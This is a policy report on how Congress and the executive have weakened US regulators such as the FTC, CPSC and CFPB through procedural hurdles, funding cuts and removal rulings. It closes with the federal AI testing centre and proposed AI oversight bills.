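Few people defend fake reviews, but a rule that would have made subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start drew lawsuits from trade associations for cable, advertising and home-security companies. The FTC had estimated the rule's effect at under $100 million a year and skipped a preliminary analysis that the 1980 act requires above that figure. A judge at the hearing put the effect higher. In July 2025, six days before the rule's main provisions were due to apply, a federal appeals court struck it down because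 the FTC had skipped the analysis. The extra steps seem to hinder the FTC most when a rule has opponents who can afford to sue.

The loss has mattered more since 2021, when the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of recovering customers' money in court. Walters notes that the FTC then gave up a claim for nearly $500 million against a drug company. The FTC can still seek refunds and fines from companies that break a rule, but only if it has already written that rule.

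### Overreach or sabotage?

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, says in *The FTC and Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking* that Congress added the extra steps after a run of unpopular rules, and that the steps have worked as intended. The children's advertising plan fits this account. Even a friendly newspaper ridiculed it, and the Senate refused to rescue it after consumer groups made their case.

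The funeral rule fits the view that industries were protecting themselves. It mostly required funeral directors to list their prices and tell the truth, and the conservative Heritage Foundation supported it. Even so, the House voted about two to one to stop it. One sympathetic member told Pertschuk he couldn't help because a leading funeral director had been his campaign treasurer for ten years. The FTC issued the rule in 1982, and it remains in force.

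A separate objection is that Congress was stopping proceedings before the FTC had decided anything. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine attacked this in the Congressional Record as a "preemptive prohibition". Defenders of Congress can reply that a proposal alone forces an industry to spend heavily on lawyers.

In "Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?" (*Journal of Political Economy*, 1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran questioned whether the FTC had ever run out of control. They found that the mix of FTC cases followed the views of the senators who oversaw it. Those senators had wanted an active agency until the late 1970s, when more conservative senators replaced most of them. On this evidence, the FTC was carrying out the wishes of an earlier Congress. Moe disputed the finding, arguing that it gave too little weight to presidents and the agency's own leaders.

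### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

When Congress created the CPSC in 1972, it excluded several products from the commission's authority, including cars, medicines and guns. Cars and medicines already had regulators, but guns had no safety regulator. In 1974 a gun-control group asked the CPSC to ban handgun bullets under a separate law on hazardous substances, and a judge ordered it to consider the request. Congress responded in 1976 by forbidding the commission to restrict the making or sale of guns or ammunition. The CPSC can therefore seek the recall of a toy gun or a gun safe, but no federal agency can order the recall of a pistol that fires when dropped.

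In 1981 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, wanted to abolish the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress kept it but cut its budget and restricted its power to set safety standards. The commission may not impose a standard if a voluntary industry standard would reduce the danger adequately and most companies are likely to follow it. An industry that fears a strict rule can therefore try to prevent it by writing a milder one. Industry engineers know their products and can act quickly, so it is reasonable to prefer voluntary standards where they work. But the commission issued only about nine mandatory standards under this procedure in the next thirty years.

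Congress also tightened the limits on naming products. Before the CPSC publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it has to take these steps:

1. It sends the company the information and normally allows 15 days for comment (30 days before 2008).
2. It takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and fair.
3. If it decides to publish over the company's objection, it gives 5 more days' notice, and the company can sue to stop it.

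A stricter rule applies to companies' own hazard reports. The CPSC generally must keep them secret unless the company consents or agrees to a recall, or the commission files a complaint or formally finds that public safety requires disclosure.

In May 2018 the CPSC warned that infants had died in inclined sleepers after rolling over, but it named no product. Parents who owned one such sleeper, Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, could not tell from the warning that it covered theirs. The CPSC and Fisher-Price did not name the Rock 'n Play until 5 April 2019, when they reported ten deaths. On 8 April *Consumer Reports* linked it to at least 32 deaths, using data in which CPSC staff had mistakenly left company names. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the sleepers on 12 April.

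The disclosure limits explain only part of the delay. Staff also had to work out whether the sleeper had caused the deaths. The commission could have used its public-safety exception, but negotiating with the company was easier, and the company had little reason to hurry.

Companies have good reason to fear false accusations. In 1973 the CPSC mistakenly kept toys made by Marlin, a small Wisconsin firm, on a list of banned products after Marlin had fixed them, and the firm lost much of its business. With advance notice, Marlin would probably have caught the error. But preventing such errors takes far less protection than the present law gives, since a company can correct a factual mistake in a day or two.

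### What the toy recalls restored

By 2007 the CPSC had shrunk to about 400 staff, from nearly 1,000 in 1980, and had one full-time toy tester. It had lost its quorum that January. That summer companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, because of lead paint or small magnets that children could swallow. The toy industry's association asked for mandatory testing because it needed parents to trust toys again before Christmas.

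Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, by 424 to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. It set strict limits on lead, required independent laboratories to test children's products, and raised the maximum fine for a series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million. It also let the CPSC use a faster procedure to write standards for cribs and other infant products, and ordered a public database where people could report dangerous products by name. The commission's budget rose from about $63 million in 2007 to $118 million in 2010.

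The recovery was mostly limited to the kinds of products involved in the scandal. Congress shortened the notice periods for naming a product but kept the disclosure limits, so they still applied to the Rock 'n Play. Voluntary standards still took priority over mandatory ones for most goods that weren't for children, and guns stayed exempt. Makers of handmade toys, who couldn't afford the tests, won some relief in 2011. The House also voted that year for a rider to defund the database, but the rider didn't become law.

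### Why breadth makes enemies

A company facing one FTC rule had little power alone, and most members of Congress had no reason to care about its complaint. Dozens of such companies, spread over every district, could support one another's amendments to a single bill, and its expiration gave them a shared deadline.

Wide jurisdiction doesn't make this outcome certain. The FTC had policed deceptive practices in most industries since 1938, but they revolted on this scale only after it threatened many of them at the same time. The alliance also had limits. Lobbyists against the children's advertising plan worked to defeat the funeral directors' amendment because they feared that such an unpopular cause would sink the whole bill. Wide jurisdiction can also bring a regulator allies, as it did with unions and older people, and it makes the regulator harder for any one industry to capture.

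The financial crisis of 2008 did less to restore the FTC, a broad regulator, than the toy recalls had done for a children's-product regulator. The House voted in 2009 to let the FTC write all its consumer rules by the ordinary procedure. Advertisers and other businesses that had played no part in the crisis lobbied against this, and negotiators dropped it from the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act let a new consumer finance agency use the ordinary procedure, but let the FTC use it only for rules on car dealers.

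## Do independent funding and protected leadership keep a regulator safe?

Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and debt collection. Its designers expected lenders to fight it, so they gave it funding that Congress does not vote on each year and a director whom the president could not fire over a policy disagreement. ATF had neither defence, and the FTC had only the second. By the end of 2026 the bureau had lost its director's protection, almost half of its maximum budget and about a third of its staff, and three federal judges had ordered its leaders to request the money to run it.

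### The bureau's original defences

The bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose income is mainly interest on the bonds it owns. Each quarter the CFPB's director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". Dodd-Frank capped the yearly total at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for rising labour costs. Those expenses were about $4.98 billion, so the cap started at $598 million, and by fiscal 2025 it had grown to $823 million. The appropriations committees have no right to review the money, an ordinary rider doesn't apply to it, and the bureau stays open during a government shutdown.

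Congress could have charged lenders fees instead, but fees had recently left the Office of Thrift Supervision dependent on banks that could choose another regulator. One savings bank, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's income. The bank failed in 2008 after years of weak supervision, and Dodd-Frank abolished the office.

The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a five-year term, and the president could remove the director early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A bureau with one director also can't deadlock or lose a quorum. But the Senate had to confirm the director, and in May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would confirm nobody until Congress replaced the director with a board and put the bureau's money under annual appropriations. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a Senate break in January 2012, on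 the same day as the labour-board appointments that the Supreme Court later held invalid. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, although Congress had made neither change.

### Seila Law and control of the director

Seila Law, a California firm that offered debt relief, refused to hand over documents in a CFPB investigation. It argued that the Constitution did not allow one person to hold so much executive power without answering to the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that earlier cases had allowed Congress to protect the members of some commissions from being fired at will, but not a single director with powers this broad. Seven justices thought the rest of the law could stand without the director's protection, so the bureau survived.

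The bureau's independent funding also helped to defeat its director's protection from removal. Roberts reasoned that a president who can't influence an agency through the yearly budget has even less control over its director. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress had long given financial regulators some independence, and that a single director is easier to hold responsible than a group.

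Democrats benefited from the ruling first. On the day he took office in 2021, President Biden asked Kathy Kraninger, Trump's appointee, to resign, and she did. In February 2025 President Trump fired Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, more than a year and a half before Chopra's term ended.

Control of the director also brought control of the money, because the bureau gets only what its director requests. In January 2018, Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting director, had requested nothing for the next quarter and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau could use its $177 million reserve. An agency with an annual appropriation has some protection against this, because Congress sets the amount and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires the president to spend it or ask Congress to cancel it.

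### The court upholds the funding and Congress cuts it

A trade group of payday lenders challenged the bureau's funding, arguing that a permanent right to draw whatever the director wanted, up to a cap, was not the appropriation by law that the Constitution requires. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022. Mortgage bankers and home builders, who were not allies of the bureau but relied on its rules, warned the Supreme Court that voiding those rules could disrupt the housing market.

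The Supreme Court upheld the funding by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorize spending for stated purposes. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the scheme let the bureau pursue its own agenda without congressional control.

The ruling left Congress free to change the formula, and Congress did so in the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The House had voted for a cap of 5 percent. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee proposed zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this would break the rules for budget bills. The final law set 6.5 percent, which reduced the fiscal 2025 maximum from $823 million to about $446 million.

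The bureau's independence from annual appropriations made the cut easier to pass. Congress used budget reconciliation, a procedure for changing taxes and permanent spending that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Reconciliation doesn't cover ATF's annual appropriation, so a majority that small could not have cut it this way.

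This is a hard case for the test of duty and means. Congress openly amended the bureau's own statute, and defenders of the change could say that a cap limits funding but doesn't guarantee it. But the bureau kept all its duties while the maximum it could draw fell by 46 percent.

### An acting director who wanted the bureau gone

The biggest threat to the bureau came from the executive branch. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025. He had publicly vowed to abolish the bureau, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ. He ordered staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment because its balance of $711.6 million was "excessive".

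The National Treasury Employees Union and several other groups sued, and in March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., blocked the shutdown while the case continued. In April, after an appeals panel narrowed her order, the bureau sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 employees, which would have left about 200. The panel then restored the block on mass layoffs, but in August it ruled 2–1 for the administration.

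The panel reasoned that employees must take complaints about losing their jobs through the civil-service appeals system, and that the other plaintiffs were challenging a general plan to shrink the bureau, not a specific decision that courts can review. The argument was reasonable, since judges don't normally manage an agency's staffing, but the system's main appeals body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, had no quorum at the time. In December the full appeals court set the panel's ruling aside and agreed to hear the case itself, according to the law firm Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*.

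| Stage | Staff |
|---|---|
| Before the cuts | About 1,723 |
| Plan of April 2025 | About 200 |
| Actual staff when the bureau submitted its 2026 plan | About 1,174 |
| Plan of March 2026 | About 556 |

These staff totals, except the one in the April 2025 plan, come from Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026). The bureau argued that 556 people could do everything the law requires. On 19 June 2026 the full appeals court refused to let it carry out the new plan immediately and sent the question back to Jackson.

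### What counts as earnings?

While that case continued, the administration found another way to cut off the bureau's money. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that "combined earnings" meant the Federal Reserve's profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022. In 2023 it took in about $164 billion in interest on its securities and paid out about $281 billion, largely to banks that keep reserves with it. Under the office's reading, the bureau therefore had no earnings to draw on, even though its cap was less than half of one percent of the Federal Reserve's revenue.

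Reading "earnings" as profit had some basis, because companies often use the word that way. Funding the bureau while the Federal Reserve is losing money also delays the Fed's return to paying surpluses to the Treasury. But the Fed had kept paying the bureau through more than three years of losses. Jackson rejected the profit reading on 30 December 2025, writing that it "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau", as quoted in OPB's *Judge orders Trump administration to continue to seek funding for the CFPB* (2025). Vought requested $145 million on 9 January but said he still disagreed.

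Judge Edward Davila of California went further in March 2026, in a suit by three community groups. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026) reports his ruling that the bureau's director has no authority to decide what the central bank's earnings are, and must request whatever money the bureau reasonably needs for its legal duties. Davila added that tying the bureau's funding to the central bank's profit would deprive it of money during economic turmoil, when consumers might need the bureau most.

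According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), a federal court in Oregon ruled for 21 states and the District of Columbia in September, and held that the refusal to request money also violated the separation of powers. By then Mark Paoletta had replaced Vought as acting director. The Federal Reserve had returned to profit by March, so the dispute over earnings matters less in practice for now.

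The lower cap still matters because $145 million a quarter is $580 million a year, far more than 6.5 percent allows. Vought had warned that the bureau would run out of money in late 2026 at its existing staffing. In July the bureau's chief financial officer told Jackson that it could now continue indefinitely at its current size if its spending grew no faster than the official index of labour costs. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026) reports that the officer attributed this to savings and staff departures. A future director who wanted 1,700 employees again would therefore probably need Congress to raise the cap first.

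The layoff case is on hold while the Senate considers Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Both sides agreed that Johnson, if confirmed, should decide whether to pursue the layoffs. Jackson's injunction remains in force meanwhile. The Banking Committee approved the nomination 13 to 11 in September, over Democratic objections that Johnson was too close to the industry (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)). The full Senate had not voted by 7 December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it to act (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026)). If nobody has been confirmed by 3 January 2027, the parties must tell Jackson the next day whether they want the pause to continue.

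The court orders kept the bureau in existence, but judges can't easily make a director investigate anyone. In the Associated Press report *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, Sweet (2026) describes the bureau as largely inoperable since early 2025 and notes that much of its recent work has gone into undoing its earlier work. In February 2025, for example, it dropped a lawsuit it had filed the month before, which alleged that Capital One had cost savers more than $2 billion in interest.

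### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026, six years after *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court extended presidential control to commissions. In March 2025 Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, without giving a cause. Under the FTC's statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued, and a trial judge relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) to order her reinstatement, which an appeals court upheld.

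President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a pro-business FTC commissioner, over policy differences. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary in *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect commissioners from such firings, since the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court. Congress relied on that decision for decades when it designed other commissions.

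In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court overruled it by six votes to three. Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it, as the law firm Gibson Dunn reports in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Constitution's framers had considered giving executive power to a council and chose one president instead. The accountability argument for presidential control is strong, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The drawback is that a commissioner investigating a president's ally now knows that the president can end the investigation by firing them.

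The ruling affects the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the credit-union regulator as well as the FTC, according to Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*. It has led one law professor to argue that AI regulation should rely more on outside auditors. Limits on how many commissioners can come from one party don't solve the problem by themselves. The FTC may have no more than three members from one party, but that limit doesn't require the president to appoint anyone from the other.

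The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations about mortgage applications. Cook denied the allegations, and the Court sided with her. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains that the majority accepted a narrow protection for governors because of the tradition of independent monetary policy. According to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), Trump lost because Cook had not had a chance to answer the charges. On that reasoning, he might be able to try again after a hearing.

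The Federal Reserve also supervises banks and writes rules for them, which looks much like the FTC's executive work. The concurring and dissenting justices pointed out that the Court had not settled how much of this work governors who are protected from removal may do. The Federal Reserve's exception is unlikely to help the CFPB. Dodd-Frank placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve System, but the bureau doesn't set interest rates, and *Seila Law* had already decided its director's status.

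### Who pays, and who approves the spending

Other regulators have many kinds of independent funding. For agencies often described as "fee-funded", whether they may spend the fees without a yearly vote matters more than who pays them.

| Regulator | Main source of money | Who approves the yearly amount | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Federal Reserve earnings | Its director, up to the cap | A hostile director, or a lower cap |
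| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Assessments on national banks | The Comptroller | Banks can switch to a state charter |
| FDIC | Insurance premiums from banks | Its board | A hostile board, or a change in its statute |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fees on reactor owners and other licensees | Congress | Cuts, riders and shutdowns |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Fees on securities trades | Congress | Cuts, riders and shutdowns |

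The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. In recent years, fees have covered roughly $800 million of a budget of about $944 million. The commission still can't spend the money until Congress appropriates it. Cutting its budget saves taxpayers little, because lower spending mostly means lower fees for the companies it regulates. But those companies also want licences decided quickly, so having too few reviewers hurts them.

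In 2010, the Senate's version of Dodd-Frank would have let the Securities and Exchange Commission spend its fees without a yearly appropriation, but negotiators gave it only a small reserve fund, capped at $100 million.

The bank regulators' funding is safer from Congress, but *Slaughter* gives the president more power over the FDIC's leaders, and independent funding protects an agency's work only as long as its leaders want to do that work.

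### Safeguards that don't depend on removal

Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, warned against relying too heavily on removal protection in "Insulating Agencies" (*Texas Law Review*, 2010), which appeared as Congress was creating the CFPB. She was mainly concerned with capture, since a commissioner with a secure job can still give in to a well-organized industry. She looked for features that would make the contest between industry and consumers more equal, including secure funding, limits on officials' jobs before and after their service, other agencies that share the same task, and the ability to publish information that the public can use.

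The CFPB's record supports much of this. Congress had let state attorneys general enforce the bureau's statute, and when the bureau dropped its Capital One case, New York's attorney general brought a similar one. States also led the funding suit in Oregon. The bureau's public complaint database gives consumers and reporters evidence that doesn't depend on the director's opinion of a company. Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to collect complaints, which gave Judge Jackson a specific duty to protect in the injunction.

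Limits on officials' outside jobs are harder to judge. A strict ban on recruiting from regulated companies could have kept out Johnson, whom the Chamber of Commerce supports for his long experience in financial policy. But a regulator that hires nobody from banking may not understand what banks are doing.

Protecting ordinary staff is another safeguard, because career employees keep records and finish cases when directors change. The Trump administration has argued that the civil-service law takes power that belongs to the president. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman of New York rejected that argument, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and *Slaughter* concerned only an agency's leaders.

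### Does insulation provoke the attack?

Critics of the bureau blame its designers for much of this. In 2016 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that its director had more unilateral authority than any other federal official except the president. Businesses that thought the bureau was overreaching could not expect their representatives to restrain it through the budget, or the president to replace its director. Both Supreme Court cases began when companies cited the bureau's insulation as a reason to resist its demands or rules.

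Mulvaney made the same complaint while he was the bureau's acting director. In April 2018 he told a House committee that the law required him to appear before it but arguably not to answer its questions. He asked Congress to fund the bureau through annual appropriations and to make its director answer to the president. The rules that insulate a regulator protect any director, including one who dislikes the agency.

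But insulation can't be the whole reason for the attacks. The FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency also spend money without yearly appropriations, and they have faced nothing similar, perhaps because banks want deposit insurance and national charters. Congress has restricted ATF for decades, even though ATF has always depended on annual appropriations. Which industries a regulator antagonizes, and how much those industries need the regulator, seem to matter more than where its money comes from.

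Independent funding protected the CFPB for about fourteen years. In 2017 the House voted 233 to 186 for a bill that would have put the bureau under annual appropriations and let the president fire its director at will, but the Senate never passed it. Under Obama, the same House majority that made ATF's inventory rider permanent could not enact a cut to the bureau's funding. The comparison is imperfect, because Obama was defending an agency he had just created against new limits, while the ATF rider had already been in force for years. The bureau's funding became vulnerable once one party held the White House and both chambers, and even then that party lacked the votes and procedural permission to take all of it.

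## Which of these tools already bear on AI oversight bodies?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, tests what new advanced AI models can do and how safe they are. It has none of the defences Congress gave the consumer bureau. It has no statute of its own, no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, and it can't make companies hand over models for testing. Congress is responsible for the small budget and the missing statute, and the executive branch is responsible for most of its other weaknesses.

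### An office without a statute

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the Commerce Department to set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and the body took its present name in 2026.

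Neither renaming needed a vote in Congress, and closing the centre probably wouldn't either. The test of duty and means is hard to apply here because no law specific to CAISSI requires it to test anything. A commerce secretary who disliked the work could assign its staff to something else.

The Trump administration has found more uses for AI testing. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new AI models. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

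Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre is not guaranteed the full amount. The money comes through NIST from the same Commerce and Justice act that funds ATF, and is about one dollar in every 8,260 in that act. The centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

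CAISI is funded through the same appropriations act as ATF, so an AI rider would pass through the same subcommittees, closing negotiations and final vote as the gun riders. A single sentence barring the use of funds to test unreleased models would end much of CAISI's most useful work. For now, CAISI and ATF run on the same stopgap funding.

### Seven months of executive decisions

Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after three months, giving no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head as well (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

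The Senate had no part in any of this, because the director's post doesn't require its consent. The Senate was partly responsible for ATF's long vacancies, but only the administration can appoint or remove CAISI's director. The time limits in the Vacancies Act don't apply either, so Raman can do both jobs for as long as the administration likes.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Congress forbade an agency to publish gun-trace data, whereas here the executive branch stopped publication and members of Congress objected. No law had required the centre to publish the reports.

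Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

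A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. That is plausible, since test results are of little use unless they reach someone who can act on them. Some people outside government also expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. The end of public reports makes that worry harder to dismiss, because outsiders can no longer compare what the testers found with what the government did.

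| CAISSI's condition | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| No statute of its own | The executive created it by order, and Congress has not passed a law for it |
| About $10 million a year | Congress |
| No power to compel testing | Congress |
| No permanent head since July 2026 | The executive |
| No published reports | The executive |
| Informal reporting to the White House | The executive |

Congress could reverse several of these changes without a new authorizing statute. A sentence in the spending acts kept ATF out of the DEA, and a similar one could stop the Commerce Department from moving CAISI's work elsewhere. Congress would have to renew it every year.

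### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep it inside NIST. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a director within three months. The director would evaluate frontier systems, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, and join any White House process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

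These are real gains, because a secretary could no longer close the centre or drop its work without defying a statute. But the bill would also write several of the limits described in earlier sections into the centre's founding law:

- **Money.** It authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorization is only permission, and the appropriations committees could provide less.
- **Staff.** The centre could hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal federal hiring and pay rules. These are the people whom AI companies can most easily outbid the government for.
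- **Data.** Nobody could publish information that a company had provided without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activity.
- **Publication.** The director "may" publish an evaluation but need not.
- **Authority.** The director would have no power to make or enforce rules.
- **Duration.** The section would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last year of authorized money.

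The limit on data matters most. Suppose a company gives the centre test results showing that its model can help someone build a biological weapon. The centre could warn the company and the security agencies, but a state regulator could not use those results to require a safeguard. The bill is unclear on whether this limit also covers results the centre's own staff get by testing a model the company has lent them. A cautious lawyer would probably assume that it does, much as health officials read the rider on gun research broadly.

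There is still a good argument for the restriction. Testing would remain voluntary, and companies would disclose less if they expected to be penalized for what they disclosed. A regulator with the power to demand the same facts could also gather them independently. But no federal AI regulator has that power yet, so for now the protected information might be all the government had.

Neither the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, nor Obernolte defended the low figures. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, which would exceed the British institute's budget of roughly $80 million. He withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, and also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on experts. Babin supported a higher figure and promised to settle it later. This looks more like caution about the bill's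 chances than an attempt to cripple the centre, but a cap adopted out of caution would restrict the centre just as much.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed something much closer to a real regulator. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. It would sort developers into three tiers, and each tier would also have the duties of those below it.

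| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
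| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The yearly audit of a large developer checks only whether the company follows its own framework, as the newsletter Policy Gradients points out in a favourable commentary. The licensed evaluator of a very large developer must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. EPA weighs the benefits and risks of pesticides in a similar way, but under the bill a private body would do the weighing.

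The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the evaluators and write the rules. The under secretary would follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure, without the extra steps that slow the FTC. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days.

The text also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Companies keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing. If a dangerous model one day needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the regulator would have to ask Congress to amend the law.

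The commerce secretary, not the under secretary, would hold the strongest power. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable with a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of the order.

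These safeguards protect companies from a reckless secretary, but the bill offers less protection if the secretary fails to act. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would only have to consider it. According to the summary, this power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, so no other agency could do so if the secretary did nothing.

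The new office's funding is another weak point. None of the nine sections in the summary provides any, so the office would presumably depend on the Commerce and Justice appropriations act, as CAISI and ATF do. Evaluators need a licence before they can work for the largest developers. If a rider barred spending on licences, those developers would still have a legal duty to hire evaluators, but nobody could approve the evaluators. Thomas Bean faced a similar problem when he had a right to apply to ATF for relief but a rider barred it from spending money to act on his application.

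The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Trahan's revision of November 2026 would answer some of the objections by having the Senate confirm the regulator's head, assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, and allowing states to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Senate confirmation would give the head more standing than a secretary's appointee has, but it can also leave an agency without a confirmed head for long periods, as it has at ATF, which has had three confirmed directors in twenty years. Assigning evaluators would remove a conflict of interest, since an evaluator who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

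In September, Senate negotiators were reportedly working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act rather than a finished bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). These are among dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

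### Stopping the states

While Congress has argued over a federal AI regulator, some of its members have tried several times to restrain the states, which already have AI laws. In the earliest attempt, in May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have left state AI laws in place but barred states from enforcing most of them for ten years. This closely resembled the weakening described throughout this report, except that it was aimed at other governments' regulators.

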